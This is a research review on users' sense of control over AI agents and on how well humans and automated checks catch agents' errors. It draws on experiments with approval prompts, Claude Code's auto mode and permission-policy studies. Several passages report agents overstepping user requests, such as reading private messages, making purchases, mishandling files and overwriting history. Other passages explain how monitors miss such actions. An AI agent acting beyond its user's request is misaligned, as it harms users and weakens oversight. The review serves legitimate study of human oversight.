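In a second experiment, Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation to test how a computer's help affects the feeling of control. Twenty-four people each moved a mouse pointer to one of two targets, and hitting the target caused a beep. Software either left the pointer alone or pulled it towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high strength. At the highest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

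The average errors were −16.8 ms with no help, −16.3 ms with mild help, 9.9 ms with medium help and 4.5 ms with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was significant. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so people may be able to accept some assistance without feeling less in control. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point beyond which the feeling of control weakens. Four settings on one task are too few to locate such a point, and the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The researchers also designed the task so that the computer would almost never misread which target a person wanted, a kind of mistake that AI agents make regularly.

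Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested something closer to approving an agent's plan. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft got in the way. There were four levels of automation:

1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
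2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
3. The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything while the participant watched.

After each trial, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay before the message appeared. After nine trials at each level of automation, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell.

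The fourth level is a poor comparison because participants did not press the button themselves and timed the delay from a green light. The first three levels are more informative because each ended with the same button press, so the difference must have come from what people did beforehand. The third level resembles a calendar agent that selects Tuesday, fills in the details and waits for a click. On this evidence, a user who clicks "Approve" will feel less like the cause of the change than one who picked the day.

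However, automation had no significant effect on estimates of the shortest delay, 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, but they offered this explanation after seeing the data. They also report an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's time estimates and ratings. Each correlation uses only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly.

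### When a computer carries out an instruction

The user of an AI agent gives an instruction, and the agent acts on it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) adapted an earlier experiment in which one person's action prompted another person to act, replacing the second person with a computer.

In the first of two online experiments, pressing a key caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In half the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the others, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

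The second experiment dropped the beep and turned the task into a game. Participants pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a ghost-like character moved that way to win or lose 10 points. The table shows which gaps participants perceived as shorter than they were.

| Gap | First experiment (35 people analysed) | Second experiment (47 people analysed) |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Binding | No beep |
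| Beep to computer's voice | No clear binding | No beep |
| Key press to computer's voice | Not measured | Binding (average error −41.9 ms) |
| Computer's voice to movement | No binding; the gap seemed too long | No binding (average error 30.6 ms, p = 0.059) |

Choosing the direction made no significant difference to binding in either experiment. In the second, participants also rated how far they had caused the character to move, and choosing the direction clearly affected these ratings. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they chose the direction, and that they had not when the computer chose it, even if they won points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not instinctively feel agency over the final outcome of an instruction but can judge that they caused it.

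The conclusion about judgement is better supported than the one about feeling. The last gap started with the computer's voice, not the participant's key press, so neither experiment measured whether people felt the movement was close in time to their own action. Didion and colleagues also used a regression to remove the effect of a gap's length from the errors, then analysed what was left. If they used a single regression for all the gaps, as seems likely, the leftover errors would average about zero. A negative error for one gap would then force a positive error for another, so comparing each with zero would reveal little. They report a similar pattern in the raw errors from the first experiment, which lessens this concern. The difference between the early and late gaps is still a real finding.

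These key presses are also very different from delegating work. The whole sequence took under two seconds, the only stakes were points in a game, and the computer always did what the arrow key specified. Didion and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the results apply to personal agents. Participants almost never chose to lose points, and the researchers dropped the few trials in which they did. The experiment therefore can't show whether people accept that they caused a bad outcome they had asked for, which matters most when an agent sends the wrong email.

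### Whether binding measures agency at all

These conclusions about the feeling of control all assume that binding reflects a sense of agency. It might instead reflect a belief that one event caused another, whoever was responsible. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it move by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the virtual hand as when they pressed the button themselves, but weaker when the button moved by itself. One of the researchers wrote on the blog NeuroBanter that the brain may perceive any events as closer together in time if it takes them to have a common cause.

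Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, reply that the original result may be a side effect of how people judge time. When long and short gaps come in random order, people's estimates drift towards the average, which can hide a difference between conditions. When they tested 26 people with gaps of the same length grouped together, the average estimate was 271 ms when people pressed the button and 335 ms when they watched the virtual hand. But they also found more binding (shorter estimates) for real presses when they went back to a random order, and a direct replication did not reproduce the original result either, so drift towards the average may not explain it.

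The dispute has continued. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, found that movement produced binding but intention added nothing. They attribute the effect to how the brain combines sensations and predicts their timing. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) had already suggested that controlling when something happens might be enough to produce binding, although it left open whether binding could contribute to a sense of agency.

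Perceived causation probably accounts for much of temporal binding, and a person's own action adds to it. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020), children and adults perceived a shorter gap when an experimenter's action caused an effect than when two events were unrelated, and the shortest gap when they acted themselves.

In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues compared two ways of judging a time gap on the online platform that Didion and colleagues used: estimating it in milliseconds and reproducing it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns. At several lengths, people who caused an effect estimated a longer gap than people who only watched. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to their comparison condition, in which the start of the gap was easier to see. Even so, a measure whose direction can change with the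 procedure is a weak basis for choosing between two versions of an agent.

### Asking people how much control they felt

Questionnaires avoid the problem of interpreting time estimates in milliseconds. They also suit longer tasks, because people can't usefully estimate in milliseconds a half-hour gap between a request and the resulting email. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of household robots, used six questions adapted from a validated scale, covering control, intention, free will, decision-making, responsibility and how predictable the outcomes were.

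Twenty-one people imagined using four robots and rated their feeling of control over each from 1 to 5. They gave the highest ratings to the robot they steered themselves. Ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted alone after learning from the user's demonstrations, about 1.9 points lower for one that ran on the manufacturer's program, and 2.0 points lower for one that a hired operator steered. The ratings depended more on who had decided how the robot should behave than on whether it acted alone. An agent that follows a user's own rules might likewise preserve more of the feeling of control than one that follows its maker's defaults. But the participants rated only descriptions and didn't have to deal with a robot's mistakes.

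Ratings of control can also reflect other experiences. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) confirmed that tapping one's arm produces more binding than pressing a button. They then had 42 people play a shooting game with both inputs and rate statements such as "It felt like I was in control of the movements during the task". Participants did not rate the arm higher than the button. They played better with the button, and the researchers suggest that this affected their ratings of control.

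Control ratings reflect more than success, though. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm, and more automatic steering improved performance but lowered the rated sense of agency. An evaluator of the calendar agent should ask separately how well the job went, how much control the user felt, and who the user thinks caused each result. It also helps to ask about control before revealing whether the right people got the email.

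### Four combinations of felt and real control

An evaluator can test whether a user has real control by changing the user's command and seeing whether the outcome changes. To measure the feeling of control, the evaluator has to ask the user or use an indirect measure. A user can have either one without the other.

| | Example with the calendar agent | Does changing the command change the outcome? | Control rating |
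|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and real | The user types "Wednesday instead", and the agent changes the plan before it emails anyone | Yes | High |
| Felt but absent | The user presses "Pause" and the button lights up, but the emails have already gone | No | High |
| Real but unfelt | A rule the user set last month stops the agent from emailing the client while the user is at lunch | Yes | Low |
| Neither | The agent moves the review under settings that only the employer can change, and the user finds out afterwards | No | Low |

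*Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) shows that an interface can make people feel more in control without giving them more control. Participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped automatically whatever they did, and they knew that such trials existed. In half of the automatic trials, the circle flashed when they pressed the key. People felt more control over the stopping when the circle flashed, although the flash had nothing to do with it. A "Pause" button that changes colour before the agent has paused could mislead users in the same way. A safer design would change the label to "Pausing" and show "Paused" only after the agent has stopped.

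The third case is less dangerous but can waste effort. A user who doesn't feel the effect of a rule they set may check every email by hand or stop using an agent that was already under control. A message such as "Held because of your rule about outside emails" would show the user that their earlier decision caused the hold.

### Responsibility for an approved plan

Because the sense of agency affects how responsible people feel, Didion and colleagues recommend interfaces that make users stop and think about their responsibility before giving an instruction. This could help a user who approves plans out of habit. But an interface can make users feel more responsible without giving them any more control.

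The feeling of control is a poor guide to who is to blame. *It's Not My Fault* (2012) reports weaker binding when an action led to a loss of money, so people may feel less agency in the cases where someone asks who was at fault. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) reports that people also feel less agency when they order others to act than when they act themselves. A manager who orders a dismissal is still responsible for it. Likewise, a user who says "I only clicked Approve" may be honestly describing how the click felt, but that feeling alone does not excuse them.

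The click that approves an agent's plan is the same, and may well feel the same, however much control it gives the user. Suppose a user approves a plan and the agent emails a new meeting time to the wrong client. If the plan showed the wrong address, and the user had time to read it and could have changed it, the user shares responsibility for the mistake. If the plan said only "notify attendees", the user approved sending emails but had no chance to reject that address. If the plan showed the right address and the agent used another, the user approved something the agent didn't do.

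*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against creating moral crumple zones by adding people to a chain of delegated tasks merely to absorb liability. When an agent is about to send an email, a box labelled "I take responsibility for this action" could create such a zone if the screen doesn't show who will receive it. The paper proposes letting routine steps run smoothly and requiring a justification or manual step when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected. That would direct the user's effort to where it is more likely to matter, provided that the agent recognises when it is uncertain.

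An employer investigating the misdirected email would therefore need a record of what the approval screen showed, how long the user had to respond, which changes the user could make, and what the agent then did. It would also need to know whether the user was free to refuse. An employee who must approve 200 plans before lunch has a working "Reject" button but little opportunity to use it, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that target.

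## Whether users catch an agent's errors

A user with plenty of time and a working "Reject" button still has to notice an error, such as a wrong address. Evaluators can test this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many of them users reject. That count is easy to misread, because a user who rejects everything catches every error but makes the agent useless.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

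Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty work from sound work and how readily they reject anything at all. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI systems. When a user checks the calendar agent's emails before they go out, each email has one of four outcomes:

| | User rejects it | User accepts it |
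|---|---|---|
| The email is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The email is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong emails the user rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct emails the user rejects.

The theory assumes that every email gives the user an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions form one bell curve for right emails and another, further along, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the user can't tell right from wrong at all. The response criterion, c, is how wrong an email has to look before the user rejects it, counting from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the user leans towards accepting. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the formulas are

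d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion back into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose three users each check 100 emails, of which 20 are wrong:

| User | Wrong emails rejected, of 20 | Right emails rejected, of 80 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 17 | 24 | 1.6 | −0.3 |

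All three users are about equally good at telling wrong emails from right ones, but a test that counted only hits would rank the suspicious user far above the others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. For the calendar agent, such an item could be an email correctly addressed to a client's private account.

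The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one email in 100 is wrong, and approving a wrong email does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ideal user rejects an email only when what they see is at least 9.9 times as likely in a wrong email as in a right one (99 ÷ 10). People who approve nearly everything from a reliable agent may therefore be acting sensibly.

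Small tests need a correction because a user who catches all four planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. Adding 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the planted errors gives a rate of (4 + 0.5) ÷ (4 + 1), or 90%, which no longer makes d′ infinite.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output. The usual questionnaire for trust comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, though most researchers cite the version published in 2000. People rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, note that trust may not perfectly predict reliance. Someone who distrusts the calendar agent may still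 approve its emails on a Friday evening because they want to finish work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, similarly notes that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work. It requires both a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, so neither a trust score nor an approval rate can measure it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat it as part of the most demanding form of oversight, in which the person and the AI system together may do better than either alone. Modelling in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that a tendency to accept AI advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

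Human-factors researchers call it complacency when people monitor automation too little because it usually works, and automation bias when they give its output too much weight. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss problems the automation doesn't report, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. A user makes an error of omission if the calendar agent doesn't report a bounced email and the user doesn't check. Approving the wrong client's address on the agent's recommendation, despite having the right one on the invitation, is an error of commission.

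*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention, as is normal when someone delegates a job to an agent. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends partly on attention, so telling users to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

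An AI system can also change what users regard as enough evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when a system recommends an answer, people mix their judgement of the recommendation with their judgement of the task. Two systems could then produce the same overall accuracy but lead users to make different kinds of error.

Field data from programming may show the same process over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Between their least and most experienced reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while effort on comments about particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed flat, which makes a general drift towards leniency less likely. Reviewers may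 also have learned, correctly, which kinds of agent code were safe to pass.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Before making an automated check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether users would catch a dangerous command. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. As they worked, Claude Code asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no damage.

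The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode had allowed. Using both checks on every command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Blocking also declined over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

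In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of its plans. Anthropic attributes the difference to people examining plans more closely, and the information they are shown probably contributes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most permission prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative kind of prompt. But the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught, because it includes users who changed their minds or simply preferred something else, such as an afternoon meeting instead of a morning one.

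The experiment is limited because Anthropic was assessing its own product and its testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and said he would like more independent confirmation.

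Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions came from people's own projects, but a model graded the harm. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

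### Estimating sensitivity without a false-alarm rate

The published results don't include how often the same testers rejected safe commands, so nobody can work out their sensitivity from the experiment alone. The 3% rejection rate from real use can stand in for the missing figure to show how the calculation works. Φ⁻¹(0.136) is about −1.10 and Φ⁻¹(0.03) is about −1.88, so

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

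c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5.

On these figures, the testers were about half as good as the three email users at telling bad from good, and they were as inclined to accept as the trusting email user. A low hit rate would then arise both because dangerous commands didn't look very different from safe ones to the testers and because they refused a command only when it looked very bad.

The result is only illustrative, because the 3% comes from other people doing other work. Some of the commands they rejected were presumably bad, so those rejections weren't false alarms. The result is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Treating the other 7% as false alarms would halve d′ to about 0.4.

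The missing figure also makes the decline over a session hard to interpret. If testers kept rejecting 3% of safe commands throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. If their rejections of safe commands dropped to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.9 and they had only become more willing to approve commands. A reminder that some commands are dangerous might help people who had become more willing to approve, but it would mostly make people who were no longer reading reject more commands, whether safe or dangerous.

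### Code that passes the tests

Users can see a dangerous command in the prompt, but other errors appear with no warning on the screen. The best evidence on whether users catch these comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the tests. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functionality.

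Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. This is a hit rate, and d′ can't be calculated from it without also knowing how often participants "corrected" code that was already right. The hit rate also depends heavily on the defects, ranging from 75% in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest.

Confidence was a poor guide to who had found the problem. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results before the last three tasks didn't significantly improve the match between confidence and success. The Magentic-UI trace study found something similar with its new display.

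Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects: beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing one's clients would help more in catching the calendar agent's errors than having used many agents, but the study didn't test that.

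Participants in the preliminary interviews said that an obvious failure made them pay attention again. One recalled that an AI system's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the main experiment, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This result would be worrying if it held up, since most agents now produce long runs of correct work between failures.

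This finding may not be reliable, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The paper's totals also imply that participants resolved 14 silent defects after a visible failure, one more than these two groups contain. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

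### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, running it with their own inputs or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

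In one task, users could do a lot of checking and still miss the agent's error. The agent had to add up a member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled amounts, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error, nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it at once, because the total should be zero.

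The researchers traced how far people got on each of the 71 silent-defect tasks:

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who read and edited the code directly fixed two more defects. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people checked something, but not anything likely to be wrong. Counting checks would therefore have made nearly everyone look diligent. In five cases, people had proof of the defect on their screen and misread it.

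People did extra checking on about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted, perhaps because the first round's results had shown them that passing the tests wasn't enough. Practice with the interface could also have contributed.

Participants wore smart glasses and a watch so that poor checking might be detected automatically. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who resolved the defect rested their gaze on fewer points per minute than people who missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rested their gaze on more points per minute during the task they got right. The overall pattern seems to have come from differences between people rather than from better checking, so an alarm based on it could have gone off for the wrong users.

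The heart measures failed for other reasons. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Readings from the watch didn't reliably differ between resolved and unresolved defects, or between correct and faulty code. Signs of arousal declined gradually during the session, probably as people settled in. Averaging over a whole task may also have hidden any change during the few seconds in which someone spotted a problem.

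Simpler signs were better indicators of whether people resolved the defect. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking, so an evaluator who treated keystrokes as a sign of engagement would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

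People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat useful for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, but they showed little about which of two people had checked more. The 16 people who succeeded on one task and failed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task they got right, on a five-point scale.

### The case for automated review

If people approve most dangerous commands, a designer can have software do the checking, improve the approval prompts, or ask people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions. The evidence for automated review is strongest for actions that are dangerous regardless of who the user is. Software doesn't tire, and auto mode's blocking rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Automated review should also be compared with what people actually do. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions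 start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically.

Unlike the human testers, the automated check has a published false-alarm rate. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. A slower second stage rechecked the blocked actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, far above any estimate for people here, though with only 52 bad actions the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

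In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Such errors in interpreting intent limit the method. Auto mode is designed to stop an agent that is told "cancel my job" and cancels whichever job has the most similar name. But no check can account for a colleague never working on Tuesdays if nobody has written that down. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still advises users to review changes to those systems themselves.

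### The case for better prompts

People did badly when the prompt showed them a line of code, but they might do better with a clearer question. The file-mishandling study gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt whether to approve it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts for a danger that is harder to spot. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

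Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The next added the exact details, and a third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. Treating a denied unsafe request as a hit gives these results:

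| Prompt | Unsafe requests denied | Safe requests denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| With instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, stated as a consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Better prompts helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones and made them more willing to refuse. Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted change in unsafe approvals runs from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to keep reading. If only one request in a thousand had been unsafe, they might well have skimmed these prompts too.

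Median decision time also rose, from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 33.2 with the consequence statement, and workload on the NASA-TLX rose from 27.3 to 43.0. For someone who faces 100 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt add up to about 28 minutes, which is a lot when most of the prompts are about harmless actions.

A prompt can also limit the damage from careless approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The researchers replaced the unlimited "Always Allow" with narrower versions, such as permission for one folder, so that a user who clicks without reading grants much less access.

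### The case for fewer human decisions

People might read prompts properly if they saw only a few, each at a point where their answer mattered. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should stop for the user to check its work. The model weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work, given how often the agent gets a step right. For example, if an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step job and the user finds it at the end, the agent has to redo eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds at 10 seconds per step. If the user finds the mistake at a check after step 4, the agent redoes three steps, which takes 30 seconds.

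In an experiment with 48 people, these intermediate checks reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had only a few recent steps to look at. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error happened early and about 2% when it happened in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error happened late.

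The result is promising for questions of intent, which come up early. Asking "Do you mean the 10:00 review?" before doing anything else would prevent the calendar agent's worst mistake. But the model minimises time, and in it a misdirected email counts as a step to redo. Also, six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep checking an agent that rarely makes errors.

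Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people better at answering them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required, for a d′ of about 1.8. This is much better than the estimate for the coding testers. There were only 18 prompts, they were in plain language, and more than a third concerned excessive actions.

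Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all the groups reported a high level of control.

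Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, and 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. A test of error detection needs errors that participants would agree are errors, which is another reason to ask them beforehand what they want.

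A third group in Yan's study combined automated review with human decisions. A model let eight of the actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. People then approved 46% of the excessive actions. The prompts had the same wording as in the other groups. Putting the user's original request next to the action, as Hossain and colleagues did, would at least show people what they were being asked to compare. A good next experiment would be to test that kind of prompt on requests that a model has already singled out.

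## How a whole system is tested before people rely on it

Experiments on approval prompts change one part of an interface at a time, but a company deciding whether to give its staff the calendar agent needs to know whether the agent, its screens and its users together produce acceptable results on an ordinary working day. Human-factors engineers find this out through validation. They have representative users work with the complete system in realistic conditions, and compare the results with limits set in advance.

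### What validation adds to other tests

Verification checks a design against guidelines, as in a usability inspection. A benchmark tests the agent without its users. Validation tests the agent and its users together, for example by measuring how many wrong emails still reach a client.

*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could review such tests for new nuclear plants. O'Hara and colleagues consider it inadequate to validate a complex system by showing that its components are reliable, as engineers used to do, because performance depends on how the parts work together. For example, if the calendar agent became more reliable, its users might read less of what it shows them.

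Unlike most research, which isolates the effect of one factor, such as transparency, by holding everything else constant, validation also tests the system under the varied conditions it would meet in service. Evaluators deliberately let people's experience, the time pressure, the faults and other such conditions vary, and check whether performance stays within the limits. They look for causes only when it doesn't, so a pass is evidence that the system is good enough, but not of which features made it so.

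### Validating a nuclear control room

O'Hara and colleagues recommend a validation team that is independent of the designers and includes experts in test design and data analysis. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as real crews do. They should not include people from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen because they are known to be good.

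The simulator has to reproduce the control room's layout, alarms, procedures and noise, and deliver information with the same delays as in the plant. It should also include displays that none of the scenarios require, because real operators have to find the right display among many irrelevant ones, and the test would be too easy without them.

The scenarios range from normal start-up to failed instruments, failed displays and serious accidents. They cover every human action rated as important in the plant's risk analysis. Some scenarios put crews under strain, such as a flood of signals after a long quiet period. O'Hara and colleagues warn against filling the sample with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar to the crews or certain to end well.

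With so few crews, random assignment may not even out the differences between them, so the evaluators give each crew a similar range of scenarios and balance the order so that the easy ones don't always come first. Crews train beforehand until their performance stops improving, but never on the test scenarios. Staff who play people outside the control room follow scripts, because a helpful answer over the telephone could keep a crew from failing.

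The evaluators measure performance at several levels, which the table illustrates for both settings.

| Level | In the control room | With the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Water level and pressure stay within limits | The right meeting moves and the right people know |
| Main tasks | Monitoring, deciding and controlling the plant | Checking the plan and stopping a wrong email |
| Tasks created by the interface | Finding and arranging displays | Scrolling back through the trace |
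| Situation awareness | Knowing what the plant is doing | Knowing who has not yet heard |
| Workload | Enough to stay alert, but not too much | The same |

A good result alone is weak evidence, since an automatic safety system may have prevented a bad outcome after the crew lost track of the plant's state. The evaluators find errors of omission by comparing the crew's actions with a list of what the scenario required, and errors of commission by analysing the actions the crew took.

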